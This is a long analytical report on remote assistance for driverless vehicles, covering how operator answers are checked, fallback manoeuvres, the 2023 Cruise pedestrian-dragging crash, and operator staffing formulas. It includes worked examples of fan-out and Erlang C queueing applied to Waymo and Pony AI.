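All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. This claim is much more credible when the remote operator suggests a path than when the operator answers a question.

When an agent suggests a path, the car can check it against what its own sensors detect and repeat the check as it moves. A laser sensor can detect something solid ahead without anyone identifying it, and the measurement does not depend on the agent's opinion. Waymo states in its letter that it tests in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions. The published video of a car waiting for a cyclist shows the check working.

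Legal and social facts are different because a road can be clear of obstacles even when the car isn't allowed to use it. A laser sensor detects the same clear lane beside a school bus whether the bus's stop arm is out or folded away. It also detects a clear lane when an officer has just closed it with a hand signal. The car has to interpret the signal to determine whether it may proceed, and it contacted the agent because its interpretation was uncertain.

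A small calculation shows the difficulty. Let *p* be the car's own estimate of the probability that the bus's signals are active, and let *a* be the share of such questions that agents answer correctly, whichever answer is right. After the agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are active is

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

The table applies the formula to invented values.

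| The car's own estimate that the signals are active | After "No" from agents who are right 98% of the time | After "No" from agents who are right 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 3% | 27% |
| 90% | 16% | 69% |
| 99% | 67% | 96% |

A car that starts at 60% and trusts its agents should now be almost certain that the signals are off. It would keep its own reading after a 98% accurate agent contradicted it only if it had been about 99% sure beforehand, and then it would have had little reason to ask. So a car can reject a wrong answer mainly when it did not need help. Waymo's cars do sometimes ask when they can already proceed confidently, and in those cases checking the agent's answer against the car's own reading may work.

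The right-hand column may be more accurate for difficult scenes. Agents see through the car's cameras, so glare or a blocked view can mislead them as well as the software. Even if a company's agents are right 98% of the time overall, they may be less accurate on the questions that are hardest for its software.

The car's decision also has to account for the consequences of a wrong answer. Suppose a company considers passing a bus with active signals 100 times as bad as waiting for one without them. In that case, the car should go only if the probability of active signals is below about 1%, so even the 3% in the table is too high. Waiting for a bus to finish loading usually does little harm.

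Waymo points out in its recall report to NHTSA that a car passing a school bus can still detect and avoid people. This reduces the danger, but the law requires drivers to stop because a child can come out from behind the bus too late for a moving car to stop. This happened in Santa Monica when the girl came out from behind a queue of cars.

### Asking better questions

"Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" can mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. An agent who merely could not see any lights might also answer "No". It would be clearer to ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out. If an agent then confirmed that it was a school bus but denied seeing a stop arm that the software had detected, the software could identify the stop arm as the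 point of disagreement.

Asking agents about visible facts also leaves the traffic rules to the software, which can apply the law of the state the car is in. This matters when a company's agents answer requests from many cities. This approach does not work for every request, because an agent asked about a police officer's gesture has to interpret what the officer wants.

An agent should be able to answer "I can't tell", and the car should then keep waiting if it is in a safe place. Without that option, an unsure agent has to guess. Waymo measures how long its agents take, so they may feel pressure to answer quickly. If speed counts towards their assessment, the company should not count "I can't tell" against them.

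Agents also need to know how the car will act on their answer. The screen might show "If you answer No, the car will pass the bus" next to the question. Zoox's letter describes a tool that shows staff the robotaxi's planned actions, and Motional's cars send a proposed plan with their requests. An agent who sees a planned path past a school bus has a second chance to notice the mistake.

The tool should show the agent the evidence along with the question. If the question is about a school bus's flashing lights, it should show a few seconds of video instead of a single frame, with a close-up of the lights and stop arm beside a wider view of the street. The close-up should get priority when a weak connection forces the software to compress the video. Showing the software's own guess is more questionable, because it can direct the agent to the right part of the scene but can also lead a hurried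 agent to agree with it. For a high-stakes question, the tool could reveal the guess only after the agent has answered.

Some actions deserve a second opinion because a car that has waited too long can still leave, but it can't undo passing a school bus or driving into a crime scene. In the example with a 60% starting estimate, a second "No" from an equally accurate agent would cut the probability of active signals from 3% to about 0.06% if the agents' errors were independent. They won't be fully independent if both agents look at the same poor video, but the company can at least hide the first answer from the second agent. It can also limit the extra work by asking for a second opinion only when the first one would make the car move.

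After a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification and requires remedial training. This keeps an agent who has misunderstood a rule from repeating the error, but a badly worded question will still mislead the next agent. Interiano writes that Aurora investigates the causes of its staff's errors and may change its tools or procedures in response. Waymo may have done the same after the Austin case without saying so publicly. An outside audit in 2025 confirmed that Waymo's practices matched the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit looked at training and at whether agents were assisting rather than driving, but an agent who only assists can still give a wrong answer.

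### When the operator and the vehicle disagree

Most companies let the vehicle's decisions about movement override the remote operator's. This works well for collision avoidance, because a remote operator would react too slowly, but badly when the vehicle misjudges an obstacle. A car that mistakes steam for a wall will reject every path through it, and someone has to go out to the car and drive it manually.

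A safer general rule is that either the operator or the car's software can stop the vehicle, but both must clear it to move. This prevents the operator from sending the car into a cyclist it has detected, and the car from setting off into a scene that the operator considers dangerous. For the rule to help at a school bus, the software's decision has to be based on its own sensor data. In Austin, the car seems to have treated the agent's answer as sufficient. Under a stricter version of the rule, a car that still detected a possible stop arm would have stayed stopped and referred the question to someone else.

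The rule needs an exception for places where standing still is dangerous. If a car stops on a railway crossing because its software mistakes the raised barrier for an obstacle, the operator must be able to overrule the software. Walking pace is a sensible limit for this, and a second operator could watch the cameras that the first is not using. Waymo's 2 mph tool and Tesla's direct control can both move badly placed cars, but neither company explained in its letter whether a car being moved this way would still brake for a person in front of it.

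An operator's order to stop should usually take effect even if the vehicle detects nothing wrong, since the operator may know about a closure or a police request that the sensors cannot detect. The vehicle should normally choose exactly where to stop, because it has a better view of the traffic behind it. The interface needs a separate command for stopping immediately, so that a car told to stop before a flooded underpass does not drive into it looking for a better spot.

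## What the vehicle does until someone answers

A remote operator may be unable to help because all the operators are busy, the connection has dropped, or there is too little time. Every design therefore needs a fallback that works without a human. European type-approval rules, as the French Ministry for Transportation summarises them, require one even when nothing has broken. A vehicle that reaches the edge of its operational design domain, for example because fog is closing in, must perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a minimal risk condition, and must warn its remote operator if it has one.

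Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the word "minimal" is misleading, because the remaining risk can still be high.

### From slowing down to leaving the road

Fallbacks range from driving on more cautiously to leaving the road. The first two in the table give an operator more time to answer without ending in a stop.

| Response | When it suits | What must still work |
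| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue cautiously | A backup has failed, or the vehicle has a question that can wait | All driving functions |
| Slow down | The sensors' range has shrunk, or the scene ahead is unclear | Brakes, steering, and enough sensing to stop within the distance the sensors cover |
| Stop in lane | The vehicle can no longer steer or sense well enough to change lanes | One working set of brakes, and enough steering and power to hold the lane until it stops |
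| Pull over | A shoulder or kerb is close | Brakes, steering, power, and sensing to the side and rear |
| Leave at the next exit | The fault is mild and the road has no safe shoulder | Nearly full driving ability for several minutes |

Even the simplest stop can require steering as well as braking. A car that slows gently from 65 mph, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about ten seconds and 140 metres to stop, and on a bend it has to steer all the way. A driverless vehicle therefore needs a second way to brake and steer, with a separate power supply, and a second computer with enough sensors to guide it. The backups have to be independent, because two steering motors on one battery both stop when the battery fails.

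To choose a response, the software first has to establish what still works. It then identifies the stopping places it can reach with that equipment and compares them, and it has to repeat the comparison as it drives, because another part may fail or a gap in the traffic may close. The comparison comes down to a sum:

*total risk = distance to the place × risk per kilometre + time until recovery × risk per minute of standing there*

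The table applies it to a truck with a damaged sensor on a freeway. The values are invented, including the driving risk of 0.01% per kilometre.

| Stopping place | Distance | Risk per minute of standing | Total if recovery takes 30 minutes | Total if it takes 90 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the lane | 0 km | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| On the shoulder | 0.3 km | 0.0005% | 0.018% | 0.048% |
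| Beyond the next exit | 3 km | Close to 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The shoulder is the best choice if a crew arrives within half an hour, but the exit is better if it takes an hour and a half. A company that doesn't know how long its recoveries take can't tell which fallback is safest. Nobody knows the other values precisely either, so designers are likely to turn rough estimates into fixed rules, such as never stopping in a freeway lane if the vehicle can still reach the shoulder.

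### Where a stop creates a new danger

| Place | New hazard | Who is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet street | Others pull out to get past the vehicle | Mainly cyclists and oncoming drivers, at low speed |
| Motorway lane | A collision from behind at high speed | Passengers, people in the vehicles behind and, later, the recovery crew |
| Level crossing | A train that cannot stop in time | Passengers and the people on the train |
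| In front of a fire station | A fire engine cannot get out | People waiting for help somewhere else |

On a motorway, moving to the shoulder removes most, but not all, of the danger. In the US, a human truck driver who stops there has ten minutes to set out warning triangles, the farthest about 200 feet behind the truck on a divided highway. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. The US trucking regulator has granted an exemption that lets these trucks use warning beacons on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Todd Spencer, president of an association of independent truckers, called this a relaxation of safety standards. A beacon can start flashing the moment the truck stops, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder to place it. But triangles warn drivers before they reach the truck, and a beacon on the cab may be hard to see from behind a tall trailer.

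A level crossing is the clearest case for driving on with damaged equipment. US crossing signals must start at least 20 seconds before a train arrives. At 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's tool for moving cars out of freeway lanes, a car would need about 17 seconds to travel 15 metres and clear the tracks, which could leave an operator only about three seconds to notice the problem and respond. The vehicle should not enter a crossing until there is room for it on the far side, and if it develops a fault on the tracks, it should keep going as long as it can move.

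A vehicle that stops in front of a fire station may detect nothing dangerous, because the people at risk are at another address. The software can avoid the spot only if its map marks the station's exit as a place where the vehicle must not stop. If a fault leaves the vehicle there anyway, a remote operator can help, for example by phoning the station and sending a crew to move the vehicle.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

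A fallback can also injure someone directly. In San Francisco, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise (2024) later released a report on the crash by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against the signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The table combines Exponent's timings with those Koopman pieced together from both investigations.

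| Time from the Cruise car's impact | The car | Remote staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.9 seconds before | Travelled at 17.6 mph as the Nissan hit the woman in the next lane | Not connected |
| 0.8 seconds before | Did not yet brake as she landed in its lane | Not connected |
| 0.25 seconds before | Began to brake and steer right | Not connected |
| 0 | Hit her at 18.6 mph, and its software recorded a side collision | Not connected |
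| 1.78 seconds after | Stopped | Not connected |
| 1.83 seconds after | Set off to pull over, with her underneath | Not connected |
| Within 5 seconds | Was still dragging her | Connected to video and audio |
| 5.8 seconds after | Detected a mismatch between its wheels and began to stop | Connected |
| 8.8 seconds after | Stopped for good | Connected |
| 3 minutes after | Stationary | Received a 14-second video that left out the dragging |
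| 8 minutes after | Stationary | Heard from emergency crews, who asked them to keep the car still |

The collision software estimated where the car had made contact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was so low and close to the bumper that the lidar sensors used for this tracking could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software treated a side collision as less severe and selected a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software searched for a stopping place farther on.

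The first fallback ended only when a second one stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin, and the mismatch in wheel rotation put the software into a degraded state that required a stop. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

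It is less clear what the remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, understood. A Cruise employee interviewed them more than a week later, after a press report had made the dragging public, which may have affected their memories. According to the notes, one had seen the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car "was already pulling over". Koopman infers that the staff knew about the dragging almost at once. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either person, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never settled exactly what the team saw.

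Whatever the remote staff saw, they labelled the crash a minor collision, and Cruise took about two hours to raise it to its highest level of severity. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer looking through the remote centre's data worked out that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Later that day, Cruise staff preparing to brief NHTSA planned to say the car was designed to pull over after a collision that remote staff had labelled minor. But the car had begun to pull over before any remote staff connected to it. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

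### Holding still after a collision

Once the Cruise car had stopped, a human needed to prevent its fallback, but the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to intervene. An operator who connected five seconds after the impact had less than four seconds left to understand the scene and order a stop, even if the tools allowed it. If the car had stayed where it was, in the outer lane of a street with a 25 mph limit, the operator could have taken a minute to look.

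Koopman therefore recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects. He argues that the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be underneath, should be unambiguous before the vehicle moves. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have favoured clearing the lane because the company had been heavily criticised for cars that blocked traffic. His advice is sound on most city streets, where a minute's delay does little harm. It is harder to follow in a fast freeway lane, where the next vehicle may arrive within seconds. A vehicle that has hit another car there might have to move at once, but it might have to stay put if it could have hit a person.

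Cruise chose a different remedy and updated its collision software. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 driverless systems, Cruise explained that the software picked a response based on the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. The company said that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update corrects the known mistake, but the software still decides by itself which collisions are safe to drive away from. Waymo's cars also pull over without human confirmation, and the company has not published how they rule out a person underneath.

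Road testing would probably not have exposed the defect. Cruise estimated that it could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven little more than five million in total. A defect that rare would cause such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks in a fleet driving four million miles a week, the distance Waymo reported in February 2026.

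European rules might not have kept the car still either. They bar a vehicle from resuming *normal operation* after a crash until its self-checks or an operator has confirmed that it is safe, but a pull-over is arguably part of the emergency response. A vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition may leave it only once the cause has gone, and self-checks are again enough to confirm this. The Cruise software did not classify the car's location as an acceptable stopping place, and a self-check using the same wrong position for the woman could have cleared the car to move.

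### When the connection fails

Companies differ over whether losing the connection is itself a reason to stop. Zoox writes that its robotaxis can operate fully without a link to remote staff, and can pull over by themselves if they need to. Interiano, writing to Markey for Aurora, describes plans to keep operating during network disruptions. McNamara says Waymo's cars look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot maintain a stable connection, and can keep driving until they find one. If an entire operations centre fails, Waymo's system passes that centre's work to another.

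Motional brings its vehicles to a safe state when they lose connectivity, partly so that its staff can keep track of the fleet. Nuro's vehicles do the same after a total loss. This is the more cautious policy for a single car, because nobody could help it while it was disconnected if something else went wrong. But in a fleet, one network failure can stop many cars at once, and mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan have shown how disruptive that is. Cars that keep driving avoid this disruption but are unsupervised, and a passenger who falls ill may be unable to reach anyone.

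These accounts describe intended behaviour, and outsiders have little to check them against. Markey asked the companies for their plans for handling a failed or degraded connection. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the documents as confidential, and Tesla did not explain what its cars do. None of the seven companies gave figures for how often connections fail, how far vehicles then drive or how many end up stopped in a traffic lane. The last figure would be the most useful because it would show how often vehicles that are meant to pull over stop in their lane instead.

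### Moving a stopped vehicle

The quickest recovery is for the vehicle to drive away by itself once the cause of the stop has gone. If it can't, remote staff at Waymo and Tesla have tools to move it slowly. Otherwise someone has to go to it. European rules allow that person to stand outside and drive the vehicle at low speed with a remote control, if they stay within 10 metres and can see it directly. This suits shuttles without a steering wheel. The person can also look under the vehicle first, which removes the main weakness of remote driving.

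Police officers and firefighters often arrive before the company's staff. In San Francisco, they used the Cruise car's built-in communication link to ask the remote staff not to move the car while they freed the woman. A bystander had called 911, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. He argues that remote staff should call emergency services whenever they have reason to think someone may be hurt, as Waymo's agent did after the Santa Monica collision.

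California requires companies to give emergency services a plan that explains how to contact a remote operator, how to tell whether the car is driving itself, and how to move it safely off the road. An operator's promise that the car won't move is weak protection for a crew working under it, since it depends on the connection and on software that may just have made a mistake. The crew needs a way to immobilise the car by hand, such as chocking the wheels or cutting the power, as firefighters already do with crashed electric cars. But cutting the power may disable the voice link and the cameras, and the company then has to tow a car that it could otherwise have driven away.

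Few figures on recovery times are public. Cruise's support staff reached the San Francisco crash within 10 to 15 minutes, but the car did not return to a company building until about 1:30 a.m., four hours after the impact, because the police first had to release it. An ordinary stalled car should take much less time. None of the companies that answered Markey published a typical recovery time, although it largely determines how long a car stopped in a bad place endangers other people.

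## How many vehicles one person can cover

Employing one remote operator per vehicle saves a company little compared with putting a driver in each one. According to *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), the only saving would be lower wages through outsourcing. The business case for a driverless fleet therefore depends on how many vehicles each operator can cover. That number also affects how long a car stopped in a bad place waits for help.

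### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of vehicles one person can supervise before the vehicles wait too long for attention. The simplest estimate uses two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle performs acceptably on its own, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it back to acceptable performance. Each vehicle goes through a cycle of neglect followed by interaction, and the person can help as many vehicles as there are interaction times in one cycle:

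*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

If a vehicle runs for 20 minutes before it needs help and each interaction takes 30 seconds, the full cycle lasts 20.5 minutes. One person can fit 41 interactions into that time and so can cover 41 vehicles. The "+ 1" is the vehicle the person is helping while the other 40 run on their own.

This is an upper limit because reaching it would require each vehicle to need help just as the operator finishes with the last one, and the operator to work without a pause. Real requests bunch together. Three may arrive within ten seconds and then none for several minutes, and the operator cannot work ahead during the quiet minutes.

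### Waiting because nobody noticed

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting to the formula:

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

A vehicle may wait because the operator is helping another one or has not noticed that it needs attention. In the example above, an average wait of 30 seconds cuts the fan-out from 41 to 21, and an average wait of 90 seconds cuts it to 11.

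To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew themselves, but participants had to change the drones' plans when targets or threats changed. Everyone completed an easier 30-minute session with seven such changes and a harder one with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest version listed the schedule in a text table. The most automated one armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

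Most of the waiting occurred because participants failed to notice problems. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues, and made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, fan-out fell by 36% with the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% with the others.

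One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes to relieve them. Its users kept adjusting the schedule when they had nothing urgent to do, and missed drones that needed them. An operations centre that gives its agents optional planning work between requests could have the same problem.

With three people per version, the experiment can't rank the software reliably. Its simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so its waits in seconds don't apply to real vehicles. Unnoticed problems are probably still important for people who watch vehicles. An agent who answers requests should lose much less time to them, except when a car fails to request help. Misunderstanding also reduces the number of vehicles one person can cover, because a car that gets a useless answer has to request help again.

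### Sharing one queue

Fan-out applies when each person has their own set of vehicles. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Tesla instead assign each request to an available agent, as call centres do. Call centres plan their staffing with a formula called *Erlang C*.

Let *c* be the number of operators, *s* the average time they spend on a request, and *L* the load, which is the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by *s*. A load of four means that the requests contain enough work to keep four operators constantly busy. The chance that a new request has to wait is

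*P = X / (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X)*, where *X = (Lᶜ / c!) × c / (c − L)*

and the mean wait is *P × s / (c − L)*. With five operators and a load of four, *X* is 42.7 and the other terms add up to 34.3, so *P* is 42.7 / 77, or 55%. If requests take 30 seconds each, the mean wait is 16.6 seconds.

In every row of the table, requests take 30 seconds and operators are busy 80% of the time.

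| Operators sharing a queue | Load | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 80% | 120 s |
| 5 | 4 | 55% | 16.6 s |
| 10 | 8 | 41% | 6.1 s |
| 70 | 56 | 5% | 0.1 s |

When five operators each look after their own vehicles, a request waits two minutes on average. If they share a queue, the average wait drops to 16.6 seconds with the same workload, because a request never waits for one operator while another is free. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), which considers remote supervisors for cars merging onto a highway, uses a central team for the same reason.

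A small company therefore needs more operators per vehicle than a large one to keep waits equally short. It can enlarge its pool by adding other kinds of vehicle. James Peng, chief executive of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony AI, said in its *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that its driverless light trucks could use the remote assistance it already has for robotaxis.

Splitting a pool lengthens waits. If a company certifies half of a ten-person team for one type of request and half for another, and each half has a load of four, the mean wait rises from 6.1 to 16.6 seconds. Waymo sends each request only to an agent certified to handle it, so its 70 agents are not a single pool like those in the table.

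Erlang C also assumes that handling times follow a distribution with many very short tasks. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* points out that service rarely takes zero time and suggests simulating a more realistic distribution. The formula also assumes that every request stays in the queue until someone answers it. Waymo's cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers, so real queues are shorter than the formula predicts.

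The assumption that requests arrive independently is the one most likely to cause trouble, because a power cut can trigger requests from many cars at once. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) develops a staffing method for requests that arrive in batches.

### Why average waits mislead

In the five-person pool, 45% of requests get an operator immediately, and the rest wait 30 seconds on average. About one request in 13 waits more than a minute, which is long enough for a car stopped in a freeway lane to be hit.

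Using the average load can also understate waits. Suppose a ten-person pool has a load of 6.5 for half the day and 9.5 for the other half, which averages eight. The mean wait is 1.3 seconds in the quiet half and about 50 seconds in the busy half. Since more requests arrive in the busy half, the average request waits about 30 seconds, five times as long as with a steady load of eight. McNamara writes that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing.

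Occasional long tasks cause a similar problem. Suppose five operators share work that would keep four fully busy. If one spends 20 minutes dealing with a collision, the others have no spare capacity, so the queue tends to grow until the fifth returns. This is a good reason to have a separate team for collisions, as Waymo does, even though it makes the main pool smaller.

Urgent requests should go to the front of the queue. If 5% of the requests to the five-person pool are urgent and each operator who becomes free takes those first, the mean wait for urgent requests falls from 16.6 to 3.5 seconds, while the wait for all others rises only to 17.3. If the cars label half their requests urgent, the mean wait is 5.5 seconds for urgent requests and almost 28 for the others. The label should therefore depend on the danger of waiting, not on the car's uncertainty.

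Some events require a supervisor to start watching immediately, as in the merging example in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*. For these, the company must decide how much risk of a shortage it will accept. If such events occupy four supervisors on average and arrive at random, the company needs nine to keep the chance of a shortage at any moment below 1%, even though those nine would be busy less than half the time.

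### Waymo's 70 agents

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent. It does not disclose how often its cars request help or how long a request takes, so the capacity estimates below are only illustrative. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per car. Above that rate, the queue would keep growing. If each request took two minutes, the limit would be 0.7 per car per hour.

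These limits count the whole fleet, but many cars are charging or parked at any time. Four million miles a week is about 190 miles per car per day. At an average of 15 to 20 mph, including stops, that takes roughly 10 to 13 hours. On this estimate, about half the fleet is driving at a typical moment, and each agent covers about 17 to 23 moving cars instead of 43. The 30-second limit then becomes five to seven requests per hour of driving.

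Staff time per ride is a firmer measure because it doesn't require guessing the number of requests. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Divided among 400,000 rides, that is about 106 seconds per ride, including the time agents spend waiting for requests. Nobody could drive a whole trip remotely in that time. Human Progress, quoting the newsletter The AV Market Strategist, rightly argues from the ratio that these are not "just remote-controlled cars". But the ratio doesn't establish the newsletter's further conclusion that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input, because 106 seconds is enough for three half-minute requests on every ride.

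The February count of 70 agents seems to be the latest available. With the 4,488 cars covered by the November recall, that would mean about 64 cars per agent. Waymo would need about 105 agents on duty to keep the ratio at 43 cars per agent.

Waymo has 70 agents on duty at one time. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* incorrectly gives this as the total number Waymo employs. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes 294 people working 40 hours a week, and more to cover holidays and illness.

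### Ratios in China and elsewhere

Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly for traffic safety and partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, according to a newsletter quoted by Human Progress. They have since relaxed the requirement. Pony AI reported 20 vehicles per operator in early 2025 and was aiming for 30 by the end of that year.

In May 2026, Pony AI's executives said the company had more than 1,700 robotaxis but did not say how many each operator currently covers. A fleet of that size would need 85 operators on duty at 20 vehicles each, or 57 at 30 each. Its chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, said in the *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* that the company's remote assistants give only high-level guidance and do not control the car.

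The newsletter concludes that Waymo, at 43 vehicles per agent, is well ahead of the Chinese companies. That comparison is uncertain because Pony AI may count only vehicles in service, whereas Waymo's figure comes from dividing its whole fleet by its number of agents. The operators may also do different work, and someone who has to watch for danger can't cover as many vehicles as someone who answers questions. The other six companies that wrote to Markey gave no ratio, and Waymo called its operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential in the same month that it published its fleet and agent totals.

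Wang Haojun of Pony AI calls the remote-assistance ratio one of the keys to operating driverless cars on a large scale, according to Longport. The ratio matters for costs, but it is easy to manipulate as a measure of technical progress, because a company can double it by halving its staff and letting the cars wait longer. A ratio published with the slowest 1% of response times would be much more informative.

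### Workload and task switching

A large pool can have short queues even when its staff are overworked. With 70 agents and 30-second requests, raising the load from 80% to 90% of capacity increases the mean wait from 0.1 seconds to only about 1.2 seconds. But at 90%, each agent would have just six minutes an hour between requests. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping agents at or below 70% would lower the illustrative limit for Waymo from 2.8 requests per car per hour to just under two.

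The studies behind the 70% figure did not involve robotaxi agents, so it is only a rough guide for them. It still suggests that the number of vehicles each agent can cover is usually limited by waiting times in a small pool of agents and by the agents' workload in a large one.

An agent who moves to a new request has to forget one street and make sense of another. Cummings and Mitchell count this reorientation as part of interaction time, but could not measure it separately because mouse clicks don't show when a person has understood a new situation. If reorientation adds ten seconds to each 30-second task, the fan-out in the first example falls from 41 to 31, and the load on the five-person pool rises from four to 5.3, which is more than five people can handle.

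A company could reduce switching by sending a car's follow-up requests to the agent who last helped it, but the car might then have to wait while other agents are free. A sensible compromise is to try the same agent first and pass the request to someone else if that agent is still busy after a few seconds.

Switching is harder to avoid when several of an operator's vehicles are in difficulty at the same time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes a study of how one operator performs when several vehicles request help at road works in parallel. It also raises a question from earlier research about what happens to an operator's other vehicles when one needs a full takeover. If the operator has *N* vehicles, up to *N* − 1 may then need another operator. In a shared pool, the other operators cover them automatically if they have time.

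### Shifts and breaks

According to Tesla's letter to Markey, its remote staff typically spend 7.5 hours in their seats, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch, and work at most five days in a row. Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. and 1 p.m. to 10 p.m., which overlap by an hour so that desks aren't left empty at the handover.

Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the longest in the letters. Interiano writes that the company's specialists alternate between four days on with three off and three days on with four off, and must leave their workstations during breaks. These hours may be manageable if requests are rare, but Aurora does not say how many requests a specialist handles per shift.

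Breaks also increase the number of people a company needs. At May Mobility, agents on the main shift work eight and a quarter hours, including 80 minutes of breaks. The company would need about six people on that schedule to keep five desks occupied.

Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system reassigns their work. One person's absence hardly affects a pool of 70, but it removes all the spare capacity from a pool of five with enough work for four. An agent in a small team may therefore feel unable to take a break that company policy allows.

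Zoox monitors its staff's workload in real time. If it gets too high, the company brings in more people, moves sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Only the last measure reduces the total amount of work, but it costs revenue and doesn't help immediately, because cars already carrying passengers may still need assistance.

### Software that sorts or answers requests

Companies have started to automate some of the work of handling cars' requests for help. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that it had added automatic alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send, so one decision about an area can replace many separate answers about its junctions.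 Pony AI's system notifies the whole fleet when it detects a blocked road.

This kind of grouping is fairly safe when all the cars have the same problem, but riskier when their situations only look alike. During a blackout, for example, a car at a dark traffic light with a police officer standing under it needs a different answer from a car at the next junction, where the light is out but there is no officer.

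A more ambitious approach would be to have an AI model in the operations centre answer requests instead of a human agent. None of the seven companies' letters to Markey describes such a system. The share of work it saved could also be smaller than the share of requests it answered. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 requests are easy and take an agent 15 seconds, while the other 20 take 90 seconds, for an average of 30 seconds. A model that answered all the easy ones would eliminate 80% of the requests but only 40% of the work.

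The remaining requests would take three times as long on average. Agents would no longer get easy requests between the hard ones, and they would lose some of the routine practice that makes remote assistance less vulnerable to Bainbridge's problem of fading skills. A company that still assumed 30 seconds per request would have far too few agents.

A model could instead sort the queue and leave the answers to people. If it wrongly labels a dangerous request as routine, an agent will still see it, though later. The company can limit that delay by raising each request's priority the longer it waits. If a model answers requests itself and incorrectly reports that a school bus has its signals off, a person may never see the request. The model may also make the same mistake as the car's software, especially if both use the same cameras and training data. Before letting a model answer, a company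 could run it alongside its agents for several months without sending its answers to cars, and have experts review every disagreement and a sample of the agreements.

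## When many vehicles need help at once

On an ordinary day, requests for help are nearly independent, as the staffing formula assumes, because a double-parked van in one district is unrelated to a confusing lane marking in another. But a single cause can leave hundreds of cars needing help within minutes, and it often makes that help harder to provide.

| Cause | Why many cars need help | What happens to the help |
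| --- | --- | --- |
| Power cut | Traffic lights go dark across a district | Depots lose power, and mobile masts may fail once their batteries run out |
| Network or cloud failure | Cars lose data or a service they depend on | Operators can't see or reach the cars |
| Software fault | Every car with the same version makes the same mistake | Agents have to work around the fault car by car until engineers correct it |
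| Storm | Water, snow or debris covers roads and sensors | Roadside crews have to use the same blocked roads |
| Public event | Police close some streets and crowds fill others | Phones in the crowd slow down the mobile network |

### How a backlog grows

Seventy agents who spend 30 seconds on each request can handle 8,400 requests an hour. Suppose a power cut makes a large fleet send 12,000 in an hour. Each minute, 200 requests arrive and the agents answer 140, so the queue grows by 60 and reaches 3,600 cars after an hour. If the agents answer in order of arrival, the last of these cars waits about 26 minutes.

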